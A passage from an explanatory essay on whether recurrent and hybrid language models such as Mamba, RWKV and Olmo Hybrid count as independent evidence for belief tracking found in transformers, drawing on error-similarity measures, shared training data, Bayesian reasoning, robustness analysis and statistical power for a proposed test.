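Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of the questions by chance. If they agreed on 82%, their CAPA would be only 0.04, even though they would agree more often than the first two models.

The full measure uses probabilities instead of single choices. The observed agreement is then the probability that the two models pick the same option when each answer is sampled from that model's own distribution.

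Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models make less similar mistakes when their architectures differ. They compared Falcon3 Mamba 7B, a recurrent model, with a 7-billion-parameter transformer from the same Falcon3 family and with two transformers from other developers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They chose Llama and Mistral because their accuracy was within five points of the Mamba model's.

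| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.0619 | 0.1111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama | 0.0167 | 0.0665 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.0105 | 0.0582 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama | 0.0422 | 0.1730 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.0235 | 0.1584 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The base models partly support this, because Falcon3 Mamba is more like the Falcon3 transformer, which comes from the same developer, than like Llama or Mistral. But the other comparisons suggest that architecture may matter too. In both columns, Falcon3 Mamba is less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon3 transformer is. After instruction tuning, the Falcon3 transformer is more like either of those models than like Falcon3 Mamba.

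Both patterns are hard to interpret because the two Falcon3 models come from the same developer. Models from one company often share training text, data cleaning and tuning methods, and any of these could make the two models alike. But they may not have learned from exactly the same text, so a difference in data could also explain why the Mamba model is further from Llama and Mistral. Accuracy may also matter, because the study's main result is that models make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate, even after the adjustment for chance. If the Falcon3 transformer was more accurate than Falcon3 Mamba, that could have brought it closer to Llama and Mistral.

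CAPA can be close to zero even for two identical models, so the low values for base models do not mean that the models are almost unrelated. For example, if a model gives its top option a probability of 40% and the other three options 20% each, and its top option is right half the time, its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0.04. If it put all its probability on its top option, the value would be 1. The measure depends on how confident the models are as well as on which mistakes they make.

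### Learning from the same web text

The Pile is the best-documented training dataset that recurrent models and transformers share. McGrath's (2024) master's thesis, *Training Data Memorization & Performance for Large Language Model Architectures*, describes it as 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including part of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The Pythia transformers, the original Mamba models and RWKV-4 were all trained on it. Gu and Dao report 300 billion tokens for all three, but McGrath lists 332 billion for RWKV-4. Later versions of RWKV were trained on other text, so RWKV-7's results are less directly comparable with Pythia's. McGrath also lists SlimPajama as training data for one Mamba model and a transformer called BTLM.

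Models trained on the same text can memorize different amounts of it. McGrath gave Mamba and Pythia the beginnings of passages from the Pile and measured how much of the rest they reproduced. Mamba reproduced more across the model sizes and prompt lengths tested. This is consistent with Mamba's poor results at copying a phone book, because those tests measure recall from the state, while McGrath's test measures recall from the weights.

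McGrath's finding may also explain why Mamba 2.8B did better than Pythia on rare facts and worse on altered proverbs in the tests by Huang and colleagues. If Mamba had memorized more of the Pile, both results would make sense.

Shared training text also helps narrow down why RWKV-v4 failed the emotion test. Two other models in the study by Wang and colleagues, Dolly and Oasst, were fine-tuned versions of Pythia, and they completed the test with scores of 98 and 107, close to the average student's 100. If Wang and colleagues used a standard RWKV-4 model, it was pretrained on much the same text as these two, so a lack of suitable text is unlikely to explain its failure. The fine-tuning, the prompts and the architecture remain possible causes.

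The overlap is harder to measure in newer models, which are trained on far more text. Merrill and colleagues list 2 trillion training tokens for xLSTM 7B and for the hybrid RecurrentGemma, 6 trillion for Kimi Linear, and 25 trillion for Nemotron 3 Nano, which is more than 80 times as many as the original Mamba models were trained on. Developers who collect text from the public web probably gather many of the same pages, but readers can't tell from the token counts which pages they kept. Matched pairs such as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid avoid this uncertainty because their developers set out to train both models on nearly the same text.

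Shared training text could make models with different architectures respond similarly on belief tests. For example, Mamba and Pythia were trained on the same sentences containing the word "thinks", so both could learn to associate it with false beliefs. They would then make similar errors on true-belief passages, even though Pythia looks up earlier words and Mamba keeps a state.

### Training on answers written by transformers

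Transformers can also influence recurrent models during post-training. If a transformer wrote the example conversations, the recurrent model learns to imitate a transformer's answers. For example, if a user asks about a character who missed an event and the reply explains what the character still believes, the recurrent model could learn to answer the same way, along with any mistakes in the reply.

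Searches found no developer's paper that documents such data for the recurrent and hybrid models tested. In the nearest example, outside researchers Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and RWKV on synthetic conversations.

Some indirect evidence suggests that post-training makes models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger among instruction-tuned models than among base models, and they suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. In their Falcon3 comparison, CAPA between Falcon3 Mamba and Llama was about four times as high for the instruction-tuned models as for the base models. Similar data could explain this increase, but so could greater confidence, since tuning can make a model's probabilities more extreme and CAPA depends on those probabilities.

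Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the hybrids in the theory-of-mind benchmark and the test of declining to answer, both went through post-training, so their scores may partly reflect answers that a transformer wrote. The Mamba 2.8B model in the hallucination tests is a base model and had no post-training. Its training data, the Pile, dates from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and probably contains little text written by language models.

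### Turning a transformer into a recurrent model

Some recurrent models start with a transformer's weights. This is possible because attention becomes a recurrent layer if one removes the softmax. Without it, the output is a sum of stored values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\right) q_t .$$

Many recurrent layers keep a matrix like the sum in brackets as their state. The attention layer's key then corresponds to Mamba's $B$, which determines how a token enters the state. The value corresponds to the input $x$, and the query corresponds to $C$, which reads the state.

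*The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) describes a method that uses this correspondence to copy the weights that produce a transformer's queries, keys and values into new Mamba layers. The method then adds the parts that attention lacks. The researchers first train the model with attention in every second layer, then reduce it to every fourth layer and train again. They do not change the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The finished hybrid therefore keeps a large part of the original transformer.

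Other methods aim to remove attention completely. *RADLADS* (2025) turns transformers into models based on RWKV-6 and RWKV-7. It describes recent conversion methods as first training the new layers to reproduce what the old attention layers computed, then training the whole model (the student) to match the output probabilities of the original transformer (the teacher). *Attention to Mamba* (2026) proposes converting ordinary attention first to attention without a softmax and then to Mamba, so that each change is smaller.

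Matching the teacher's probabilities is different from ordinary training, in which the model learns from the word that actually came next. For each position in the text, the student minimizes

$$-\sum_w p_{\text{teacher}}(w)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(w),$$

where the sum covers every word $w$ in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are equal, even if the teacher is wrong. Suppose the teacher gives "basket" a probability of 0.7 in a passage where Sean should still believe that the book is in the box. The student does best by giving "basket" 0.7 as well. A converted model could therefore fail a false-belief passage because its teacher did, or pass it for the same reason.

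Conversion can also take far less text than training from scratch. In one earlier method that *RADLADS* describes, the altered model trained on about 3.5 billion tokens, a little over 1% of what the original Mamba models were trained on. Most of such a model's knowledge must therefore come from the transformer. Two models with RWKV-7 layers can have very different training histories, so a tester needs to know whether each one started from random weights or from a transformer's.

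The clearest case of conversion among the recurrent and hybrid results is Huang and colleagues' altered version of Llama 3 8B. It kept the Llama weights they didn't change, so its scores don't show what a hybrid would learn on its own.

The table shows which of these connections apply to the main models in the test results. Its information on the 8-billion-parameter hybrid is based on the matched training by Waleffe and colleagues.

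| Model | Training text shared with a transformer in the same study | Post-training | Began with a transformer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2.8B | the Pile, as for Pythia | none | no |
| 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 hybrid | the same 3.5 trillion tokens as its matched transformer | none | no |
| RWKV-v4 13B | probably the Pile, as for Dolly and Oasst | fine-tuned on unnamed data | no |
| Llama 3 8B with half its attention layers replaced | Llama 3's original training text | in part of the experiment | yes |
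| Qwen3-Next 80B | overlap unknown | instruction-tuned; no account found of who wrote the data | no evidence found |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | overlap unknown | supervised examples and reinforcement learning; no account found of who wrote the examples | no evidence found |

EntNet, the recurrent network from 2018, has none of these connections to transformer language models, because it learned only from template stories.

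## Do the results count as cross-architecture evidence?

If a pure recurrent model passed a sound false-belief test, that would be good evidence that the ability does not depend on attention. It would not help settle whether the ability comes from human text or would arise in any capable system. Searches found no pure recurrent model trained on ordinary text that has passed such a test, so the question is mostly hypothetical for now.

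### Three hypotheses

Some transformers are sensitive to what a character in a story knows. The attention hypothesis is that a model needs attention to acquire this ability. Prakash and colleagues give some reason to take this hypothesis seriously, because the transformer they studied identified characters' beliefs by looking up earlier tokens. Other models may use other methods.

The text hypothesis is that any model that predicts human text well enough acquires the ability to track beliefs, with or without attention. People in stories act on their beliefs, so a model that cannot track beliefs will predict some of the words in those stories badly. On this hypothesis, a system that learned from something other than human text would not acquire the ability. Trott and colleagues came close to this view in 2022, when they reasoned that a model's success would show how much of the ability can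 be explained by exposure to language.

The capability hypothesis is that any sufficiently capable system acquires the ability, whatever it learns from. If this is true, a robot that had only watched people move around a building, and never read a word, could also learn to predict where Sean will look for his book.

If Sclar and colleagues are right that theory of mind is inherently symbolic, no plain language model has it, and models that pass the tests must do so some other way, such as by using shortcuts in the wording.

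### What a pass by a Mamba model would change

Suppose a reader who already knows the transformer results gives each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third. A Mamba model then passes the test, getting both the false-belief and the true-belief passages right. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of each hypothesis $H$:

$$P(H \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(\text{pass} \mid H')\,P(H')}.$$

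The chances of a pass in this example are invented.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance that Mamba passes | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 33% | 0.1 | 0.033 | 6% |
| Text | 33% | 0.8 | 0.267 | 47% |
| Capability | 33% | 0.8 | 0.267 | 47% |

A model has a 10% chance of passing under the attention hypothesis because it might get the passages right through some regularity in the wording. It has a 20% chance of failing under the other two hypotheses because it might be too small or have trouble with the answer format.

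The pass nearly eliminates the attention hypothesis, but the text and capability hypotheses remain equally likely. Their ratio after the test is

$$\frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{capability} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{0.8}{0.8} \times \frac{P(\text{text})}{P(\text{capability})},$$

so it stays wherever it started. A reader who began by thinking the text hypothesis three times as likely as the capability hypothesis would still think so afterwards. Mamba learned from human text, just as the transformers did, and only a system that learned from something else could move this ratio.

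The result also depends on how well the test rules out shortcuts. If shortcuts gave a model without the ability a 50% chance of passing, the probability of the attention hypothesis would fall only to 24%.

### A second pass, by RWKV

Now suppose that an RWKV model passes too. If its result were independent of Mamba's under each hypothesis, the probability of the attention hypothesis would drop from 6% to 0.8%. The second pass would divide the odds of that hypothesis by eight, just as the first did, but it would lower the probability by only five percentage points, compared with 27 for the first, because the probability was already low.

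The two results would not be independent, though. The original Mamba models and RWKV-4 were both trained on the Pile, and a tester would probably give them the same passages. If Mamba passed by using a cue in the wording, RWKV could well have learned it too. Suppose that, once Mamba has passed, the chance that RWKV passes is 0.6 under the attention hypothesis and 0.9 under the other two. The second pass lowers the probability of the attention hypothesis only from 5.9% to 4.0%, dividing its odds by 1.5.

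A third or fourth recurrent model trained on the same text would add even less. A count such as "four architectures out of four" may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems if all four models were trained on the same text and given the same test.

### What a failure would show

With the same invented numbers, Mamba has a 0.9 probability of failing under the attention hypothesis and 0.2 under the others, so a failure would raise the probability of the attention hypothesis from 33% to 69%. This assumes that Mamba was otherwise good enough to pass, which a matched pair can help to establish. If a transformer of the same size trained on the same text passes, neither the size nor the text is likely to explain Mamba's failure.

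A recurrent model's failure is much less informative without a matched transformer. Trott and colleagues tested 41 transformers, and 27 showed no significant sensitivity to the character's knowledge. If an unmatched recurrent model has the same 66% chance of failing under the text and capability hypotheses, its failure raises the probability of the attention hypothesis to only 41%. RWKV-v4's result on the emotion test is even weaker evidence, because several transformers failed in the same way. If both models in a matched pair fail, the test was too hard for models of that size and training, so it can't be used to compare the architectures.

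Even in a matched pair, a failure might mean that the recurrent model learns more slowly. In Jelassi and colleagues' copying experiments, the best recurrent model needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers, but it did learn. On academic questions with lettered answer choices, Mamba-2 almost caught up with the transformer once both had more training. A failure in a matched pair is evidence that recurrence makes the ability harder to learn from a given amount of text, which is a weaker claim than the attention hypothesis.

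Failures can also expose a false result. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures called mesosomes, but biologists later found that these appeared only when the sample was prepared in certain ways. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, gives this as a case in which varying the method revealed an artifact. Similarly, a recurrent model's failure could lead someone to notice that a belief-tracking result in transformers appears only with one wording. The failure would then be useful, even though it would not be evidence about attention.

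### Do results in several architectures make an ability general?

The best argument for generality is that models with different architectures can go wrong in different ways. If a result holds both in models that store tokens and in models that keep a fixed-size state, the details of attention cannot be responsible for it. Michaelov and colleagues make a similar argument about the order in which models learn word statistics. They write that, on a strong reading of their results, any system that learns by predicting the next word will inevitably fit longer and longer word sequences before it learns more abstract patterns.

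They found this order across three architectures and two training collections, which suggests that the prediction task matters more than the particular text. But people wrote the text in both collections, and the Mamba and RWKV models were small. Their claim is also about word statistics, and they did not test whether an ability such as belief tracking must follow.

Goel and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues (2024) as evidence for a still broader claim, that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even between vision and language. This gives some support to the capability hypothesis, because a vision model learns from images. However, people chose what to photograph, so the images also reflect human interests. Similar representations of objects also would not show that a vision model tracks anyone's beliefs.

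### Does behaviour simply follow the dataset?

James Betker, who was then training generative models at OpenAI, took a different position in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). He had noticed that his training runs turned out similar whatever settings he used. He wrote that, with enough weights and training time, nearly every model trained on the same dataset ends up at the same point. In his examples, large convolutional networks produced the same images as vision transformers, and models that generate an image piece by piece produced the same images as models that start from noise and remove it. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that a name such as ChatGPT or Claude really refers to a dataset.

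This position explains why models learn things nobody meant to teach them. Betker says models learn what a dog looks like, but also incidental facts, such as which photographs people tend to take and which words they commonly write. An association between the word "thinks" and false beliefs would be one such fact.

Goel and colleagues hold a milder version of the same view. They warn that switching to an architecture like Mamba may not be enough to give models different blind spots. They want this variety because a model is less useful for checking another's work if both make the same mistakes.

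Betker's post is short and reports no measurements, and its strongest claim is false for recurrent language models at realistic sizes. Mamba-2 made mistakes on the phone-book test at lengths where a transformer trained on the same text was almost always right, and training can't remove the limit on what a fixed-size state can copy. The architecture therefore limits what a model can retrieve from its context, though the dataset may determine what information the model learns to use.

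False-belief passages are short enough to avoid those limits, so Betker could still be right about them. If he is, a Mamba model trained on the same text as a transformer that passes will almost certainly pass too. Readers who already agree with him would learn almost nothing from the test, but those who take the attention hypothesis seriously would learn a lot.

### Are the architectures different enough?

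Agreement between a recurrent model and a transformer is informative only if the two solve the task differently. The best reason to expect this is that a recurrent model must already have stored what Sean saw by the time it reads the question, whereas a transformer can search the passage afterwards. On this view, models with such different constraints are unlikely to reach the same answers through the same accident of internal processing.

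The mathematics gives some reason to doubt this. Applying Mamba's update rule repeatedly and collecting the terms gives

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{i+1})\,B_i\,x_i .$$

This is attention without the softmax, with $C_t$, $B_i$ and $x_i$ as the query, key and value, except that the product of the $A$ terms makes older tokens fade. In Mamba-2, where each $A_t$ amounts to a single number $a_t$, the weight of token $i$ is simply

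$$a_t a_{t-1} \cdots a_{i+1}\,(C_t B_i).$$

Mamba-2's state-space layers can compute the same output either by updating a state token by token or by comparing every pair of tokens, as attention does. Dao and Gu, who introduced Mamba-2 in 2024, call this state-space duality. The result supports the objection that state-space models and transformers are too alike to count as separate evidence, though Dao and Gu were not writing about theory of mind.

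The two remaining differences are fading and the softmax. If $a$ is 0.9 at every token, a token 60 places back keeps less than 0.2% of its original weight, while at 0.99 it keeps 55%. Mamba-2 learns to set $a$ for each token, so it can retain a sentence about the book, but it determines what to keep before it receives the question. The softmax affects how sharply a model can select a token. If one key matches the query with a score of 10 and another with a score of 5, the better match gets twice the weight without the softmax and $e^{5}$, or about 148, times the weight with it. Transformers can therefore pick out one earlier token much more sharply, but this sharp selection also prevents their store from shrinking to a fixed size.

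A pass by Mamba-2 is strong evidence against the attention hypothesis if the hypothesis says that the ability needs a separate stored record of every token, because Mamba-2 keeps no such record. If the hypothesis says that the ability needs only queries that match keys, Mamba-2 has the required part. The chance of a pass would then be about 0.8 under all three hypotheses, so a pass would not change their probabilities.

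The similarity also matters more on short passages than long ones. At the end of a 100-token story, Mamba-2's state holds more numbers than the matched transformer's key-value cache, so its fixed size is hardly a handicap. Success on a long story with many people and objects would be better evidence that the ability persists when the models' memories really differ.

### When does agreement between models count?

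Philosophers of science have debated this kind of evidence since the 1960s under the name robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins started the debate with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). All models in his field contained false simplifications, and he wanted to know when a result depended on them. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably comes from the shared assumption.

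Levins also gave an example of agreement that means little. In the standard equation for population growth,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K},$$

$x$ is the size of the population, $r$ is its growth rate and $K$ is the size the environment can support. The equation implies that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population. A model of predators and prey without $K$ gave the same result. But Levins traced both results to a feature the models share, which is that a high $r$ speeds up both growth and the crash when the population is too large. Nobody had intended this feature, and it may not be true of real animals. Adding a term $-px$ for losses to other predators can reverse the result. The population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which rises with $r$. With $K = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.1$, it is 500 when $r$ is 0.2 and 800 when $r$ is 0.5.

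Similarly, Mamba and Pythia might both pass a test because they learned the same cue from the Pile. Their agreement would then reflect only their shared training data.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that models with a common assumption cannot be independent, and that Levins's procedure requires a common assumption. If that assumption produces the result in one model, it will probably do so in the next. Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006), which defends the practice of checking whether different models give the same result, reports that Orzack and Sober considered it a form of confirmation without new data that works only in unusual circumstances. The objection about data does not apply to tests of language models, since running a new model on the passages is an experiment, but the objection about shared assumptions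 does, because the models share human training text and next-word prediction as Levins's models shared biological assumptions.

The philosopher William Wimsatt asked for a weaker kind of independence, in which two methods may share a good deal as long as they fail for unrelated reasons. If each of $n$ such methods is wrong with probability $p$, all of them are wrong together with probability $p^n$, so two methods that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong only 1% of the time. The calculation with independent passes by Mamba and RWKV multiplied probabilities in the same way.

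Schupbach replies that even Wimsatt's condition is too strict for the best-known successes. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and at first connected the motion with that plant's unusual pollen. He then saw it with other pollen, and he ruled out a vital force in living matter by using minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments were far from independent, because they shared the water and the microscope, and a current in the water could have misled Brown every time. They were useful because each one eliminated a particular rival explanation by showing that the motion persisted where that explanation implied it would stop. With these explanations eliminated, the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude early in the 20th century that the cause lay in the fluid itself.

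Schupbach's criterion is therefore about rivals. A new test helps when the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts the result and some surviving rival strongly predicts its absence. If the test eliminates the rival completely, the other hypotheses share out its probability. In the example with Mamba, if the text and capability hypotheses made a pass certain and the attention hypothesis made it impossible, the probability of the text hypothesis would grow by a factor of

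$$\frac{1}{1 - P(\text{attention})}.$$

It would rise from 33% to 50%, a factor of about 1.5. For a reader who initially gave the attention hypothesis only a 2% probability, the factor would be 1.02, and the test would hardly be worth running.

To make "strongly predicts" exact, Schupbach uses a measure of how well a hypothesis $h$ explains a result $e$:

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h \mid \neg e)}{P(h \mid e) + P(h \mid \neg e)}.$$

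The measure runs from −1 to 1, and values near 1 meet his criterion. With the numbers in the table, the attention hypothesis scores 0.84 as an explanation of a failure by Mamba, but the text hypothesis scores only 0.51 as an explanation of a pass. The second score is lower because there is a 20% chance that a capable architecture fails due to its size or the answer format. If a tester could exclude those causes, the text hypothesis would score 1.

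His account also covers rival explanations that can both be true. A model might track what Sean saw and also rely on the word "thinks". These explanations still compete, because if the word is enough to explain a pass, the pass no longer supports the claim that the model tracked what Sean saw. Testing a second architecture does not rule out reliance on the word, because both models can learn the same association. Testing the same model with "goes to get" in place of "thinks" does more to rule it out and takes much less work.

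### Climate models that share code

Climate science relies heavily on agreement between models. Schupbach describes a survey by Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, who found 118 articles in six leading journals that drew confidence from such agreement. They call for checks on whether the models are independent. Models that share code, for example, may not be.

Suppose that three models all show the planet warming by more than 2°C if carbon dioxide doubles, and that all three use the same code for clouds. There is a 10% chance that an error in this code produces the result by itself. Each model also has a separate 10% chance of producing it through an error of its own. One model then misleads with probability

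$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19,$$

and all three mislead together with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.101.$$

If the three models each had separately written cloud code, with the same chance of error, the figure would be $0.19^3$, or 0.7%. Adding one model with different cloud code would lower it from 10.1% to 1.9%, while adding a hundred with the shared code could not lower it below 10%.

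Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 were all trained on the Pile, so they may share errors that come from that data. Adding another architecture trained on the same data helps only if architecture was the likely source of error. Goel and colleagues took a similar precaution when they studied whether better models make more similar mistakes. They compared models only with those of other developers, so that models built from one another would not distort the result.

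Schupbach thinks his criterion also works for climate models, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg has developed the idea. Halving a model's grid spacing can rule out the coarse grid as the source of a result, and replacing the cloud equations can rule out those equations as the source. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, disagrees about the clouds. Cloud processes are too small for grids of 50 to 100 km, so modellers have to approximate them, and different approximations rest on incompatible assumptions. If a scientist believes at most one approximation can be adequate, then the two models cannot both be right for good reasons, so that cannot explain their agreement. If the scientist believes the difference does not matter, the models are bound to agree, and running the second one tests nothing. Harris argues that being unsure which belief is true does not help.

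Harris compares cases where agreement is certain to a room of possible witnesses to a murder. Either all of them saw it or none did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. Once a detective has heard one of them, the others add no evidence. However, Harris thinks agreement can sometimes count as evidence even where Schupbach's criterion fails. In a second room, exactly one person saw the murder, and the detective does not know who. If everyone independently names the same suspect, the witness must have named that suspect.

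Her objection is weaker for tests of Mamba, because a climate model stands in for the real atmosphere, while a language model can itself be the thing under study. If the question is whether recurrent models acquire belief tracking, a pass by Mamba is a direct observation, like the motion of Brown's mineral grains, and Harris accepts that Schupbach's account suits some experiments of that kind. The objection applies again if someone uses language models to argue that children could learn about beliefs from language alone. That argument also needs the premise that children and the models learn from language in relevantly similar ways, which agreement between Mamba and a transformer does not establish.

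### Pure recurrent models, hybrids and converted models

By Schupbach's criterion, the value of a model passing a test depends on which explanation that result would rule out. This explanation differs by type of model, assuming the test can't be passed by shortcuts.

| Model that passes | Explanation it would count against | Explanation it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pure recurrent, trained from random weights | the ability needs attention | the ability needs human text |
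| Hybrid, trained from random weights | the ability needs attention in every layer | the ability needs some attention |
| Converted, with no attention left | the model needs attention when it answers | the model needs attention in order to learn |
| Converted, with some attention left | the ability needs attention in every layer | the ability needs some attention |

Pure recurrent models provide the strongest test, but they are not interchangeable. If Mamba-2 passed, a model might still need to match queries against keys to pass. A pass by RWKV-4 could help rule that out, because RWKV-4 keeps a vector that fades at fixed rates and has no matrix to search with a query. If it did, this second pass would add more evidence than the earlier calculation suggests.

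The success of EntNet, the recurrent network in the 2018 study of false-belief stories, is already evidence that a model can answer questions about such stories without attention. But EntNet was trained on the correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether a recurrent model can learn to do this from ordinary text.

A pass by a hybrid is hard to interpret because its attention layers might do all the relevant computation. The transformer studied by Prakash and colleagues needed up to three successive lookbacks. The hybrid that Waleffe and colleagues trained has four attention layers and Jamba-1.5-Large has nine, which could be enough if they sit at suitable depths. A hybrid is therefore about as likely to pass under the attention hypothesis as under the other two. If the chance of a pass is 0.8 under all three, the probability of each hypothesis stays at one third after a pass.

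This applies to Qwen3-Next, the hybrid in the broad theory-of-mind benchmark. Even a perfect score would not have been evidence against the attention hypothesis. If a hybrid clearly beat its matched transformer, that would suggest recurrent layers help with the task, but it would not show that a model can do the task without attention.

A converted model's results are not independent of its teacher's, because it learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. It could still fail if its recurrent layers couldn't do what the attention layers did. If a fully converted model passes, that is evidence that a fixed-size state can carry out the computation, though the teacher may have needed attention to learn it.

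One can estimate this roughly by splitting the attention hypothesis into two equally likely parts, that a model needs attention to learn the ability and that it needs attention to use it. Suppose a fully converted model has a 0.8 chance of passing if attention is needed only for learning, and a 0.1 chance if it is needed for use. A pass then lowers the combined probability of the two parts from 33% to 22%, whereas a pass by a Mamba model trained from random weights would lower it to 6%. Nearly all of the remaining 22% is the probability that attention is needed for learning. The version of Llama 3 8B in which Huang and colleagues replaced half of the attention layers could not provide even this much evidence, because it kept the other half.

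## What would a proper test look like?

A useful first experiment would be to give the 192 false-belief passages to Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid 7B, its close counterpart, and compare the probabilities each model assigns to the two places. This would take an afternoon on one large graphics processor. Kouwenhoven and colleagues have already run the passages on Olmo 3 7B, and their largest models took about 15 minutes per condition. Searches found no one who has run them on the hybrid.

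The result would show whether replacing three quarters of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones changes how well it tracks beliefs. It could not show that a model can track beliefs without attention, because the hybrid keeps the other quarter of the attention layers.

The tester should start with base models, since post-training by itself changes the scores. Among the 17 models Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, instruction tuning improved accuracy on the false-belief passages that end with "goes to get", and training for reasoning lowered it.

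### Differences within the Olmo pair

The two models are closely but not exactly matched. Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid on the mix of text they had prepared for the larger Olmo 3 32B, not the mix for the 7B model, though preliminary runs on the 7B mix showed similar trends early in training. The models also differ in their schedules for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Either difference could cause a gap of a few points on the belief passages.

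The best versions to compare are those from the end of mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller, better selection of text. Merrill and colleagues then extended both models to longer documents and removed the explicit encoding of word positions from the released hybrid, but not from Olmo 3.

The hybrid's general lead also depends on the training stage. At the end of pretraining, it was 3.6 points ahead on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology but 1.7 points behind on a group of completion and question-answering tasks. After mid-training, it was ahead on both, by 3.1 and 2.3 points. A lead of two or three points on the belief passages would therefore be no more than expected from its general ability.

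### Could the models have memorized the passages?

Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked for the 192 passages in the training data of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 and found none. Their evidence is much stronger for post-training than for pretraining. They searched for the exact wording of the stories and questions in about 437,000 post-training examples for Olmo 2 and 3 million for Olmo 3.

The pretraining text is far larger, and they checked it indirectly. They ruled out some kinds of source, such as code, academic papers and Wikipedia, as unlikely to contain the passages. They then searched the index of Common Crawl, the web archive, for the passages' known addresses and found seven captures, but the crawler had saved only the surrounding page and not the passages. This check could have missed a copy at another address or in a code repository.

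Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not study Olmo Hybrid, but most of their check applies to it because its training text comes from Dolma 3, the collection they examined, which was used for all the Olmo 3 models. Olmo Hybrid's post-training also follows the Olmo 3 recipe, with extra weight on tool-use examples. Ai2 publishes the data, so a tester could complete the check by searching the pretraining text for one distinctive sentence from each of the 12 stories.

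A leaked copy of the stories would probably have reached both models and raised both scores. It could still make the scores differ if one architecture memorizes more, as McGrath found when comparing Mamba with Pythia. Writing new stories would remove this problem, and there is also a statistical reason to write them.

### How large a difference could the test detect?

Suppose a model gets 70% of the passages right. With 192 independent passages, the standard error of that score is

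$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{192}} \approx 0.033,$$

or 3.3 percentage points. If the tester treats the two models' scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 4.7 points. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors:

$$2.8 \times 4.7 \approx 13 \text{ points.}$$

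The assumed score of 70% may be too high. The best of the 41 transformers that Trott and colleagues tested scored 74.5%, and Olmo 2 7B averaged only about 57% at the end of its main training stage. At 57%, the smallest difference the test could detect is about 14 points. Whether the score is 57% or 70%, that minimum is several times the hybrid's usual lead on other tests.

Both models read the same passages, though, so the tester can compare them passage by passage. Only the passages that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If these make up a share $d$ of all $n$ passages, the standard error of the difference is roughly

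$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} .$$

If two models are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, one will be right and the other wrong on 42% of passages, so pairing would gain nothing. Models trained on nearly the same text probably make similar mistakes. If they disagree on 20% of passages, the detectable difference falls to 9 points.

The passages are not independent, however. They are 16 versions each of 12 stories, and if a model associates books with boxes, this affects all 16 versions of Sean's story. If the difference between the models has a correlation of $\rho$ across versions of the same story, the variance grows by a factor of

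$$1 + (16 - 1)\rho .$$

At $\rho = 0.1$ the factor is 2.5, so the 192 passages carry as much information as 77 independent ones. The true value will remain unknown until someone runs both models.

| Passages that exactly one model gets right | Detectable difference if passages are independent | Detectable difference if $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (unrelated mistakes) | 13.1 points | 20.7 points |
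| 30% | 11.1 points | 17.5 points |
| 20% | 9.0 points | 14.3 points |

In the last row, grouping more than cancels the gain from pairing. Even if the two models scored the same, the 95% confidence interval would run from 10 points in the transformer's favour to 10 points in the hybrid's, so the result would be poor evidence that architecture makes no difference. To detect a difference of 5 points under the same assumptions, the tester would need about 100 stories with 16 versions each. Adding more versions of the existing 12 stories would help much less.

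Right-or-wrong scoring also discards information. Trott and colleagues analyse the log-odds with a statistical model that lets the effect of the character's knowledge vary from story to story. A tester could add architecture to that model to test whether the character's knowledge shifts the log-odds more in the hybrid than in the transformer. This could reveal a difference even if both language models got nearly every false-belief passage with "goes to get" wrong, as Olmo 2 7B did. The tester should also report accuracy, because a language model with more extreme probabilities will show larger shifts in log-odds without tracking beliefs any better.

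None of these calculations accounts for chance variation in training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that belief scores varied considerably among checkpoints (versions saved during training) of Olmo 2 7B. Comparing a single checkpoint of each Olmo model could therefore give a misleading difference. Averaging over several late checkpoints would help, but accounting for the random seed would require training each model more than once.

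### Questions about the facts of the story

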